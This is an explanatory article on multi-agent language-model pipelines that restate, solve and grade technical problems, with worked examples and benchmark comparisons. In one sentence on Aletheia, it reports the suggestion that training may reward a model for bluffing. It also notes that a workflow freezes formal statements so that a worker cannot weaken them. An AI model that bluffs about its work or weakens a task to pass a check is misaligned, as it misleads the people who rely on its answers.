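# Solver–manager pipelines: how language-model agents restate, solve and grade technical problems, and how the process fails

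## What a solver–manager pipeline is

A solver–manager pipeline uses several language-model agents, each with a single role, to work on a technical problem. A language model is a program that generates text. *Bolzano* (Zámečník, Kripner et al., 2026), which describes a system for mathematical research, defines an agent as one call to such a model, with a prompt for its role and some background material. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) uses a wider definition that adds a running record of the conversation and the ability to act, such as by calling tools. Both definitions fit the systems described here.

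In a solver–manager pipeline, one agent (the restater) rewrites the original problem, a second (the solver) produces an answer, and a third (the grader) judges it. The restater and the grader together make up the manager, which decides what the solver receives and whether to accept its answer. A pipeline differs from an open-ended conversation among agents because the designer fixes the order of the calls in advance, as a line or a loop. The problems usually have a definite answer, such as a physical quantity, a formula, a working program or a proof.

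Cemri and colleagues mention several reasons why designers split work among agents, including breaking a task into parts, keeping each agent's context separate and combining specialised models. They also note that the gains over a single agent are often minimal. Unlike a single call, a pipeline can lose information between agents, because the next agent may have no way to recover what the previous one left out.

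### The three roles

The restater rewrites the original problem for the solver. The original may be a forum post, an exam question or a passage in a research paper, and it often needs work before anyone can answer it and check the result. In an example from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk becomes a question about a disk of mass M and radius R, with a short formula as its answer. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this step as a map from a statement and a goal, (x, g), to a new pair, (x′, g′). They withhold the correct answer from the rewriting model so that the answer cannot leak into the new statement.

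Many papers call the first agent a planner, but planners do quite different jobs. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made up mostly of software tasks, the Planner acts as a restater, reading the full requirements and passing on what the next agent needs. The Planner in *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) returns only general guidance, and its prompt forbids calculations and answers. The Planner in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) proposes an initial answer, which makes it closer to a first solver.

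The solver receives the restatement, sometimes with the original problem, and returns an answer, usually with its working. Some designs have no restater. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), a system for competition problems, a "worker" builds the answer from the original problem and the feedback on earlier attempts.

The grader receives the answer and something to check it against, then returns a verdict. The simplest verdict is one word, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026), where the Verifier must end its output with either "approve" or "reject". A specification in *Meta-Agent* (2026) describes a solution verifier that receives a brief of the problem, the solution steps, the raw answer, a summary of the strategy and the solver's confidence. It returns PASS, FAIL or NEEDS_REVISION, a list of errors, and a "verified answer" that may differ from the solver's. The Verifier in *The Trace Is the State* (2026)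 always writes the final answer itself. A grader that replaces the answer acts as a second solver, and its answer goes ungraded unless the designer adds another stage.

| Source | First agent | Solver | Grader | Does the solver receive the original problem? | What the grader returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Planner | Executor | Verifier | No, only a brief | Pass or fail |
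| Barrak | Planner | Executor | Critic | Yes | A final answer |
| *What Do Agents Communicate?* | Planner | Solver | Reviewer | Yes | A corrected solution |
| *The Trace Is the State* | Reasoner | Actor | Verifier | Yes | A final answer |
| *Humanize Olympiad Agents* | None | Worker | Reviewer | Yes | Acceptance or feedback |

### Handoffs

A handoff is the message that one stage passes to the next. A pipeline of three agents has two handoffs, one from the restater to the solver and one from the solver to the grader. Adding a loop creates a third, which carries the grader's objections back to the solver.

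In a strict handoff, the next stage receives only the previous stage's message, which replaces the original problem. With re-grounding, it receives the original problem as well. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the same pipelines both ways and measured accuracy losses of up to 40.5 percentage points under strict handoffs. The re-grounded stages differed only in having the original problem at the top of the input.

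An agent prompted to follow a strict handoff may still read the original file if it has access to it. Kim and colleagues therefore put each role in its own container, a sealed-off part of the computer, and used the operating system's permissions to keep the full requirements from the Executor. They did give the full requirements to the Verifier. A pipeline can therefore have a strict handoff to the solver while its grader still works from the original problem.

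### The answer key and the grader's two errors

An answer key, or ground truth, is an answer established as correct independently of the pipeline, for example by an exam board, a measurement or a separate calculation. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about solar-cell materials, compares graders under three conditions. In the first, the grader gets the key and a rule for how far an answer may deviate from it. In the second, it gets retrieved passages of text but no key. In the third, it gets only the question and the candidate answer.

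When there is an answer key, grading means comparing each answer with the key. An ordinary program, called a deterministic checker, can often do this. The checker in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, converts each answer to the key's unit and passes it if it lies within a set band. It fails any answer that gives a range or a list of alternatives. A grader without a key has to examine the reasoning, or solve the problem again and see whether the results agree.

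A grader can err by passing a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or failing a correct one (a false rejection). The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers it fails. The quality of a pipeline's output depends on the solver's accuracy as well as these rates. Suppose a solver returns 80 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and the grader fails 8 of the correct answers and passes 10 of the wrong ones. Its false-acceptance rate is 50% and its false-rejection rate is 10%. The user receives 82 answers, of which about 12% are wrong. If a weaker solver returns 40 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, a grader with the same error rates passes 36 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so about 45% of what the user receives is wrong.

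A verifier's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates can differ widely. When Kim and colleagues compared their Verifiers' verdicts with those of a deterministic checker, the Verifiers passed 49.4% of the submissions that the checker failed, while their false-rejection rate stayed below 19% for every model tested.

### What people use such pipelines for

Researchers use solver–manager pipelines to work on questions nobody has answered. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several systems for proving theorems. The simplest is a generator and a verifier in a loop. Such work has no answer key, so the grader's verdict only determines which outputs people review. Zámečník and colleagues ran their system on about 3,800 open problems that language models had extracted from research papers. It flagged 485 outputs as promising enough for people to assess, and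 the team estimates that 214 of these solved the problem. The researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed the four solutions from one leading conference.

Benchmarks use the same parts to test a model, which acts as the solver. Each question has an answer key, and the verdicts add up to a score. A grading mistake therefore distorts a published figure rather than misleading someone who wanted an answer. For that reason, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, sorts every apparent failure into model error, grader error or benchmark error. Grader errors arise mainly when a rule-based checker fails to recognise a correct answer written in an equivalent mathematical form. Benchmark errors are defects in the problem or its reference solution.

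Developers also use pipelines to produce checked pairs of problems and answers for training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, needs many such pairs, and a wrong answer key rewards wrong answers. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, found incorrect keys in the question bank of PhysicsWallah, an Indian exam-preparation company. They had one model solve each question and another compare the result with the key, and they kept a question if any attempt matched. Questions that failed got four more attempts, and then sixteen. This cut the bank from 1.36 million questions to 1.25 million. The discarded 8% presumably includes sound questions that were too hard for the solver, and a wrong key could survive if one of many attempts happened to match it.

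The same division of labour applies when a model also writes the question. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes questions that require evidence from several long documents. One model writes the question and another answers it from the documents. A judge from a different model family then checks the result, though in runs close to a deadline the team instead accepted agreement between the first two models. These runs yielded 47,653 verified items.

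### Origins

Separate graders came before teams of agents. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 school mathematics problems and trained two models on them: a generator, which wrote 100 candidate solutions to each test problem, and a verifier, which estimated the probability that each was correct. The system returned the candidate with the highest estimate, which improved results about as much as using a model thirty times the size. The verifier's training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. Frameworks with several role-playing agents followed from 2023. ChatDev, as Barrak recounts, imitated a software company with agents as chief executive, programmer and tester, and MetaGPT had its product managers and architects write standard documents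 before any programming began. AutoGen supplied a general toolkit for conversations among agents. Today's pipelines combine separate grading with multiple agents, but the grader is usually a general-purpose model given a grading prompt instead of a specially trained verifier.

### A worked example: the heater at half voltage

A small problem shows how the roles can fail separately. A heater is rated 1.5 kW at 230 V but runs on 115 V. How long does it take to heat 2.0 kg of water from 20 to 80 °C if the heater's resistance is constant, no heat escapes, and the specific heat of water is c = 4186 J/(kg K)?

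The power of a fixed resistance varies with the square of the voltage. Half the voltage therefore gives a quarter of the power:

P = 1,500 W × (115/230)² = 375 W

The water needs

Q = 2.0 kg × 4186 J/(kg K) × 60 K = 502,320 J

and the time is

t = 502,320 J / 375 W ≈ 1,340 s, or about 22.3 minutes.

This is the answer key. The problem states the specific heat c because a solver that assumed 4200 J/(kg K) would get 1,344 s with equally good reasoning. Reflection's team had the same difficulty with gravitational acceleration, since some solutions used 9.8 m/s² and others 9.81. The team rewrote questions to specify the constants, units and precision.

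Now suppose the restater reduces the problem to "1.5 kW, 2.0 kg, 20 to 80 °C", with the specific heat and the question attached. The list looks complete but omits the supply voltage. A faultless solver divides 502,320 J by 1,500 W and returns 335 s. A grader that has only the restatement can check this by multiplying 1,500 W by 335 s, which gives 502,500 J and matches the required energy to within rounding. The grader falsely accepts the answer, although it made no mistake with the material it had. Comparison with the key exposes the error, since 335 s is a quarter of the correct time.

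A solver–manager pipeline raises three separate questions: whether the restatement is faithful to the original problem, whether the answer follows from the restatement, and whether the answer matches the key. The heater example can produce several combinations of yes and no answers to these questions.

| What happens | Faithful restatement? | Answer follows from it? | Matches the key? |
|---|---|---|---|
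| The restatement keeps everything; the solver returns 1,340 s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The restatement drops the 115 V supply; the solver returns 335 s | No | Yes | No |
| The restatement keeps everything; the solver halves the power to 750 W and returns 670 s | Yes | No | No |
| The restatement drops the 230 V rating; the solver guesses it and returns 1,340 s | No | No | Yes |
| The restatement keeps everything; the solver returns 1,340 s, but the key contains a misprint | Yes | Yes | No |

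A final score does not show that 230 V was a lucky guess. The value is correct, but the restatement did not contain enough information to determine it, and the same restater will cause errors on problems where the missing value is harder to guess. One reason the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives for discarding questions with missing information is that a model can sometimes reach the right answer by assuming something unstated, and training then rewards the assumption.

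An open problem has no answer key, so only faithfulness and soundness can be checked. Zámečník and colleagues audited selected results for both. They required that the source paper support the system's version of the problem and that the proof be substantially correct, because a correct proof of a badly extracted statement may not help answer the original question.

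## Choosing the design: one call, a line of stages, or a loop

The simplest design is a single call, in which one model receives the original problem and returns an answer. Every other design adds calls, so the designer has to decide which agents receive the original problem, which may change the answer, and what ends the process.

| Design | Who sees the original problem | Who may change the answer | What ends the process |
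|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | The model | The model, while it is still writing | The model finishes or reaches its length limit |
| Straight line | The first stage, and later ones if the designer re-grounds them | Any stage that rewrites what it receives | The last stage finishes |
| Solve–check–revise loop | Usually the solver and the grader | The solver, or a separate corrector | The grader accepts, or the rounds run out |
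| Manager with workers | The manager, and usually the workers | The workers | The manager accepts, or the rounds run out |

A line of stages runs each stage once. In *Reasoning With a Star*, Lee, Spiewak and Walsh (2025) tested one such design, HMAW, on solar physics questions. A "CEO" agent writes instructions for a "Manager", which writes instructions for a "Worker", which answers the question. HMAW has no grader or retry, so the user gets whatever the Worker returns.

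A loop adds a grader that can send the answer back. A design with a manager and workers goes further by not fixing the order of the work in advance. In *ODSA* (2026), an "orchestrator" keeps a running conversation about the problem and starts workers, which are fresh calls to the same model. Each worker receives only the problem and its own instruction. The orchestrator never solves anything itself, so the final answer is always one that a worker wrote.

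### Huang and Yang's olympiad loop

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) describe a loop that later teams reused. They built it for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students must write full proofs for six problems. The loop has no restater, and one model plays every role.

1. **Solve.** The prompt asks for a rigorous proof and treats a correct final answer with flawed reasoning as a failure. A model that cannot finish should return only the partial results it can prove.
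2. **Self-improve.** The model reviews its draft and continues the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of words) on reasoning in one call, and it almost always used them up in the first step. The second step gives it a fresh allowance.
3. **Write a bug report.** A verifier receives the problem and the solution, checks the solution step by step and lists every fault. Its prompt forbids it to repair anything.
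4. **Review the report.** In this optional step, the model deletes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the solution and the process returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly.
6. **Accept or reject.** The loop accepts a solution only after it passes the verifier five times. It rejects a solution if serious faults keep appearing.

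Huang and Yang repeat the whole procedure, in parallel or in sequence, until a run produces an accepted solution.

The bug report classifies faults as critical errors or justification gaps. A critical error breaks the logic of the proof. One example in the prompt is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, since 2 is not greater than 4. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete, such as exchanging a limit and an integral without showing that the exchange is valid.

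When the verifier finds a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. When it finds a justification gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. The solver therefore gets a list of faults from the whole proof instead of only the first one. Major gaps count against acceptance, as critical errors do. Huang and Yang note that a minor gap may just be a concise argument.

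Requiring five passes lowers the false-acceptance rate and raises the false-rejection rate. If each check had an independent 50% chance of missing a particular error, all five would miss it about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if each check also had a 10% chance of objecting to a correct proof, only 59% of correct proofs would pass all five (0.9⁵). Checks by one model are not independent, because an error that the model tends to overlook may pass all five. In Huang and Yang's experience, their verifier seldom missed critical errors and sometimes objected to nearly trivial steps, but they did not measure its error rates.

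The loop solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. All three failed on Problem 6. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates models on new competitions, in which each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

Huang and Yang report their own result as about 85.7%, although five of six problems is 83.3%. Their main text does not explain the figure, but it may be a share of points. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42. Five complete solutions earn 35 points, or 83.3%, which is the share that *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports for the same five problems. One more point for partial work on Problem 6 would make 36 of 42, or 85.7%. The baselines also look like shares of points, since 38.1% is 16 of 42 and 21.4%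 is 9 of 42.

The comparison did not control for computation. The loop needs seven calls to accept even a correct first draft, and Huang and Yang do not report how many rounds or repeated runs their solutions took. Their first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 also relied on hints to use induction and analytic geometry, and solving them without hints took more computation. The result shows that the loop can reach proofs that choosing among 32 attempts did not, but not how much of the gain came from checking rather than extra computation.

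MathArena's own run of the published code is stronger evidence that the method works. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5%, which would have placed 3rd among the 434 human contestants. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. The contest took place after Huang and Yang released their code, so they could not have tuned it to the problems. Here too, the loop used more computation than the model alone.

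A loop of this kind can use millions of tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) gives an upper bound of N × M × T tokens for a similar design, where N is the number of independent attempts, M is the maximum number of rounds per attempt, and T is the average number of tokens per round. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), which reuses Huang and Yang's procedure, allows 30 rounds and up to 160,000 tokens per call. If each round has one check and one revision, a single attempt can use up to 9.6 million tokens.

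### Aletheia, MarsRL and a loop with a proof checker

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser. It stops when the verifier approves a solution or after a set number of attempts. The team made verification a separate step because the model found flaws in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it. They suggest it missed them because training may reward bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

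On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. It beat Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, even when Deep Think used more computation. Feng and colleagues could not control Aletheia's computation precisely, but their comparison comes much closer to equal computation than Huang and Yang's.

Aletheia can also stop without giving an answer. It returned solutions to 29 of the 30 olympiad problems and scored 96% on those. On doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of its answers right. The option not to answer suits work on open questions (the team also ran it on 700 of Paul Erdős's problems), where experts have to read whatever it returns.

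The same kind of loop can lower a model's accuracy. In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Huang and Yang's design with a solver, a verifier and a corrector. They dropped the self-improvement step because newer models can write longer answers, and they removed the solver's instruction to put rigour first. If no solution passes the acceptance check, their system returns the one the verifier most often judged correct. They tested it on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, and averaged 32 runs. Three of the four open models scored lower with the loop than with the solver alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, for example, fell from 86.5% to 85.6%, while DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 86.2% to 88.3%.

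A loop lowers accuracy when it spoils more answers than it repairs. Suppose the solver gets 900 of 1,000 problems right. The verifier catches half of the 100 wrong answers, and the corrector repairs 15 of those 50. The verifier also rejects 36 correct answers, only 4% of the 900, and the corrector spoils half of them. The loop therefore gains 15 correct answers and loses 18. A more accurate solver leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil.

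Liu and colleagues then trained all three roles of the Qwen model. They rewarded the solver and corrector for matching the answer key, and the verifier for judging each solution correctly. A single reward for the final answer would have encouraged bad verdicts, because the corrector can still return a correct solution after the verifier wrongly rejects one. After training, the full loop scored 93.3%, an increase of 7.7 points. Most of the increase came from a better solver, which now scored 91.1% by itself, and the loop added 2.2 points to that score.

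*Humanize Olympiad Agents* adds a program to the loop. Its reviewer receives the original problem, the acceptance criteria, the candidate answer and a summary of the round, but cannot see the worker's reasoning or edit the candidate. For mathematics, the worker must write its proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Another program, Comparator, confirms that the worker has proved the trusted statement of the problem, limits the axioms the proof may use, and runs the kernel. The workflow accepts a proof only if both the reviewer and Comparator pass it.

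Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. So when the workflow formalises a physics problem, a reviewer compares the statement with the original and rejects it if it omits a physical law or assumes the answer. The workflow then freezes the statement so the worker cannot weaken it to make the proof easier.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the workflow proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition, and all six problems of IMO 2026. A single agent running the same model with tools also solved all six IMO problems, so the additional roles did not improve the result there. On the chemistry olympiad, however, they raised the score from 87.8 to 97.2 out of 100.

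On 50 physics problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31 in a single call, 41 as a single agent with tools, and 44 in the full workflow, so tools account for ten of the thirteen extra solutions. For Kimi-K3, an open-weights model, most of the gain came from the workflow. On 50 PutnamBench problems, it solved one in a single call, four with tools, and 47 in the workflow. The workflow also gives the worker a library of proved results and uses more computation, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the reviewer.

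### Comparing patterns on the same problems

Lee and colleagues compared four designs, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro: HMAW, PACE, PHASE and SCHEMA. PACE plans, answers, criticises the answer and formats it, with at most one retry. PHASE adds stages that list assumptions and equations before solving. SCHEMA chooses up to three expert agents for each problem, merges their work and checks the result against a list of requirements.

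These designs restrict what the grader sees. In PACE, the critic receives the plan and the draft answer but not the original question. Unless the critic accepts the answer with a confidence of at least 0.7, the solver tries again, and PACE returns the second answer without checking it.

| Benchmark | Task | HMAW | PACE | PHASE | SCHEMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | 91.05 | **93.41** | 92.35 | 86.36 |
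| MATH | Competition mathematics | 78.31 | **81.51** | 77.84 | 71.39 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | **79.01** | 77.10 | 77.16 | 73.36 |
| Reasoning With a Star | Solar physics | 39.52 | 41.92 | 42.51 | **44.31** |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 30.49 | 37.80 | 35.98 | **43.29** |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 53.81 | 55.70 | 60.54 | **63.23** |

No design is best on every benchmark. SCHEMA, the most elaborate, comes first on the solar physics and programming benchmarks and last on the other three. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its tracking of requirements, which helps when an answer must satisfy explicit constraints such as units or tests. On arithmetic problems, the extra stages create more chances for error.

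The table doesn't show whether any of these designs beats a single call. Lee and colleagues report a single-call score only for the solar physics questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro got 35.44%. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the designs may have been tested on a slightly different set of questions. The dataset has 158 questions, and 35.44% is 56 of 158. The four scores in the table match 66, 70, 71 and 74 correct answers out of 167, and none of them matches a whole number of correct answers out of 158. The sample is also small. At 44.31% of 167 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 7.5 points either way, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst designs.

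### A manager with workers against a single call

*Zero-Shot Self-Orchestration with Ledger-Based Control for Improved LLM Coding Performance* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026) compared a manager design with a single call. The manager reads a programming problem and writes a plan. It then repeatedly chooses the most useful next task, starts a fresh worker to do it, and runs the resulting program on the problem's sample tests. The agents share files that hold the plan, the task list, notes and the best solution so far. The process ends when the manager judges the problem solved, or after ten rounds.

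The first version of the study covered nine models. The current version covers eleven and corrects two grading faults. The benchmark's software had failed some correct programs because it gave them the wrong input, and the answer keys for four problems accepted only one of several valid answers. The table gives the corrected scores for the five models that Gao and colleagues ran five times in each condition. The test set was 100 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The last two columns count the attempts, out of 500, in which only one of the two designs succeeded.

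| Model | Single call (%) | With manager (%) | Only manager succeeded | Only single call succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8 | 92.4 | 134 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4 | 81.2 | 72 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8 | 88.0 | 47 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2 | 93.0 | 49 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4 | 92.0 | 22 | 4 |

The comparison uses the same model, problems and length limit per call (128,000 tokens) for both designs, but total cost and access to tools differ. For the three models that Gao and colleagues priced, the manager cost 2.5 to 3.7 times as much as the single call. The manager could also run programs on the sample tests, which the single call could not do.

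The manager helped partly because Qwen3.8-27B, working alone, often used up its tokens before it had written a program. On one problem it found the right method in its reasoning, but used 250,000 tokens on special cases and returned nothing. The manager wrote the same method into the plan, and a worker turned it into a correct program. In single runs with Kimi-K3, the manager raised the score from 33% to 76% when internal reasoning was switched off, but made no difference when it was switched on (86% both times).

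The manager can also lower a model's score. Qwen3.6-35B without reasoning fell from 35% to 27%. On one of these problems, the planning stage found the right shortcut but rejected it as too error-prone and chose a slower method. Every later worker receives such a plan through the shared files, so Gao and colleagues suggest giving some workers only the original problem.

Adding a manager can still be better value than switching to a larger model. GPT-5.6-Luna with a manager scored 81.2% for $1.50 per run of 100 problems, while the larger GPT-5.6-Terra scored 80.8% in single calls for $3.41. Terra with a manager came within 2.4 points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in single calls and cost about a fifth as much ($11.71 against $61.11).

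### What happens at equal cost

Most of the gains described so far came with more computation, and several studies have tested whether teams still outperform a single agent when both use the same amount. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared five team designs with one agent on questions that require combining several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, the single agent matched or beat the teams unless it used its context poorly.

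The theoretical argument behind that study rests on the data processing inequality. Let T be the correct answer, X the original problem and M a message that an agent writes from X alone. Then

I(T; M) ≤ I(T; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A handoff can lose information about the answer but cannot add any. The theorem takes no account of how hard the information is to use, though, and a model may do better with a short, clear message than with a long and cluttered original. This fits the exception that the experiments found.

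Other results depend on the model. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compared teams of three agents with single agents on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, under the same cap on calls. The team did better than the single agent when both used gpt-oss-120b, but worse when both used gemma-4-31B-it. On *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of programs with formal proofs of correctness, gpt-oss-120b did no better with chains of up to 15 repairs than with the same number of independent attempts, and often did worse.

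Roles can also add calls without contributing anything. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used an automatic process to improve the prompts of a planner, an executor and a critic, but only the executor's prompt gained any content. The three-role team made 14 more calls per task than the single agent and succeeded no more often.

### A procedure for choosing

These results favour starting with one call and making each additional stage earn its cost.

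1. **Run the single call first.** Collect problems with answer keys that resemble the intended work, and give the model the original wording. Record its accuracy, its cost and the number of answers that the length limit cut off.
2. **Give the single agent the same tools.** If the pipeline will be able to run code or check proofs, the single agent should be able to do so as well. Otherwise the test credits the roles with what the tools achieved.
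3. **Spend the pipeline's budget on the single agent.** GPT-5.6-Terra with a manager cost $11.71 per run, which would pay for three single calls per problem at $3.41 per run. A fair rival would write three programs for each problem and keep one that passes the sample tests. For numerical answers, it could return the most common result.
4. **Compare problem by problem.** Count the problems that only the pipeline solves and those that only the single agent solves. On 100 problems, 12 against 5 looks like a gain of seven points, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 14% of the time if the two were equally good.
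5. **Choose the design that addresses the failures.** If the model runs out of room, raise the limit or try a manager with workers. If it makes errors that a grader can detect, try a loop, and first measure how often the grader rejects correct answers. Separate roles are easiest to justify, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, when they have different permissions, models or expertise.
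6. **Remove stages one at a time.** Drop any stage whose removal does not lower accuracy, and repeat the test when the model changes. A loop that helps one model may only add cost to its successor.

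## Restating the problem without changing it

A pipeline gains from a restater only if the restater makes the problem easier to solve without changing it. In the 1970s, Hayes and Simon showed that people can find one version of a problem much harder than another with the same structure. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a word problem that is harder than the same relations written as equations, because the reader also has to work through the story.

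Language models are sensitive to wording too. In an example from *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025), the small model Mistral-7B correctly answers a school question about buying toys after a rewrite breaks up a long conditional sentence and changes "bucks" to "dollars". *The Wording Effect* (2026) found that rewording can either raise or lower scores. It tested eight models on 1,500 problems, with about 20 rewordings of each, and rejected any rewording that changed a number, unit or condition in a way that would alter the answer.

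*Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early method of this kind. Such methods usually put the rewriting inside the solver's prompt, so a higher score could come from the new wording or from the extra reasoning. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by having one model rewrite the problem and giving the solvers either the original or the rewrite, with the same instruction to reason step by step.

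### Four conditions for a faithful rewrite

Zhang and colleagues call a rewrite legal if it meets four conditions. The last column of the table shows how a restatement of the heater problem could break each one.

| Condition | What it requires | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Keep the entities, quantities, units, relations and assumptions | Swapping the rated voltage and the supply voltage |
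| Same constraints and goal | Drop, weaken, add or replace no condition, and ask for the same thing | Asking for the energy used instead of the time |
| Same form of answer | Keep the set of correct answers and the required type, precision and format | Asking for a whole number of minutes |
| No leaked answer | Work from the problem alone, and insert no result that takes solving to find | Stating that the heater delivers 375 W |

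A well-meant restatement can easily break the condition on the form of the answer. The original heater question doesn't specify a unit, so 1,340 s and 22.3 minutes are both correct. If the restater asks for whole minutes, the answer becomes 22, and a checker that follows the new wording would mark both original answers wrong.

A restater that has not seen the answer key can still leak part of the solution, because it can do some of the solving itself. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a problem about someone with five pen pals who stopped writing to two of them. The model that paraphrased it had never seen the answer, but it did the subtraction and wrote "the remaining 3". Such a leak gives the solver credit for the restater's work in a benchmark, and in a pipeline the solver may accept the restater's step without checking it. If the restater wrongly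 put the heater's power at 750 W, a solver that made no mistakes of its own would still return 670 s.

### Three kinds of rewrite and how the team checked them

The study compares three kinds of rewrite:

- **Decomposition** adds intermediate goals without their answers. For the heater, these would be to find the power at 115 V, then the energy the water needs, then the time.
- **Typed Reformulation** recasts the task as a different type of reasoning, such as computation, verification, planning or optimisation. The heater question could become a condition to satisfy: find the time at which the energy delivered equals the energy needed.
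- **Concept Reduction** strips away detail at three levels. The lightest removes unnecessary story, the next lists the quantities and relations explicitly, and the last moves towards symbols.

A program first checked every rewrite for missing numbers, changed units, inserted answers and formatting errors. GPT-4o, which was not one of the solvers, then compared the rewrite with the original to find changes in meaning, altered conditions and leaks. The team regenerated rewrites that failed, up to a fixed number of tries. Finally, people checked a sample.

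Two people independently labelled 240 rewrites as legal or illegal and agreed on 95% of them. Of the 12 disagreements, seven concerned Concept Reduction and five concerned Typed Reformulation. Decomposition is probably easier to judge because it keeps the original task and adds to it, whereas the other two replace the wording that a checker would want to compare.

### What rewriting gained

Zhang and colleagues took 1,064 problems for analysis and another 1,064 for testing from eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic and programming. They tested eight models, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and each model answered each wording once. They deliberately oversampled rare types of problem. Computation made up 60% of the available problems but only 16% of the analysis set, so the averages reflect the other types more than routine calculation.

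On the original wording, the models scored between 42.5% and 63.6%. (The lowest score is 43.7% in the paper's text, but its results table lists Llama-3.1-8B at 42.5%.) When the team counted a problem as solved if the model succeeded with the original or any legal rewrite, the scores rose to between 80.0% and 86.4%, an average gain of 27.6 percentage points.

No working pipeline could obtain that gain, because choosing the best wording afterwards requires the answer key. Choosing this way also credits the wording for lucky answers. If a solver has a 20% chance of getting a problem right whatever the wording, it has a 74% chance of getting at least one right answer across six wordings (1 − 0.8⁶).

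The team ran controls on GPT-4o-mini to estimate how much of the gain came from extra attempts. In each row of the table, a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| The original, once | 43.7 |
| The original, three times | 50.3 |
| The original, six times | 54.8 |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3 |
| The original and all stored rewrites of the three kinds | 76.0 |

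The structured rewrites raised the score by 32.3 points over a single attempt. Six ordinary wordings raised it by 16.6 points, so about half of the gain needed no special kind of rewrite. The other half suggests that structured rewrites help solve problems that repetition and paraphrasing do not. However, GPT-4o-mini may be an unusually favourable case.

Each problem has only one Decomposition rewrite, so the Decomposition score involves no choice between attempts. Average accuracy across the eight models was 60.5% with Decomposition and 56.0% with the original. GPT-4o-mini gained 19.3 points, but the other seven models gained only 2.4 on average, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lost 2.7.

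The effect also depends on the type of problem. Decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points on classification problems, where the solver chooses among options, while Typed Reformulation lowered it by 23.6. Concept Reduction gained 33.7 points on problems that ask for an explanation, though this figure takes the best of its three levels and so includes some luck. On computation problems, neither Concept Reduction (6.8 points) nor Typed Reformulation (6.0) gained much, even with a choice among rewrites.

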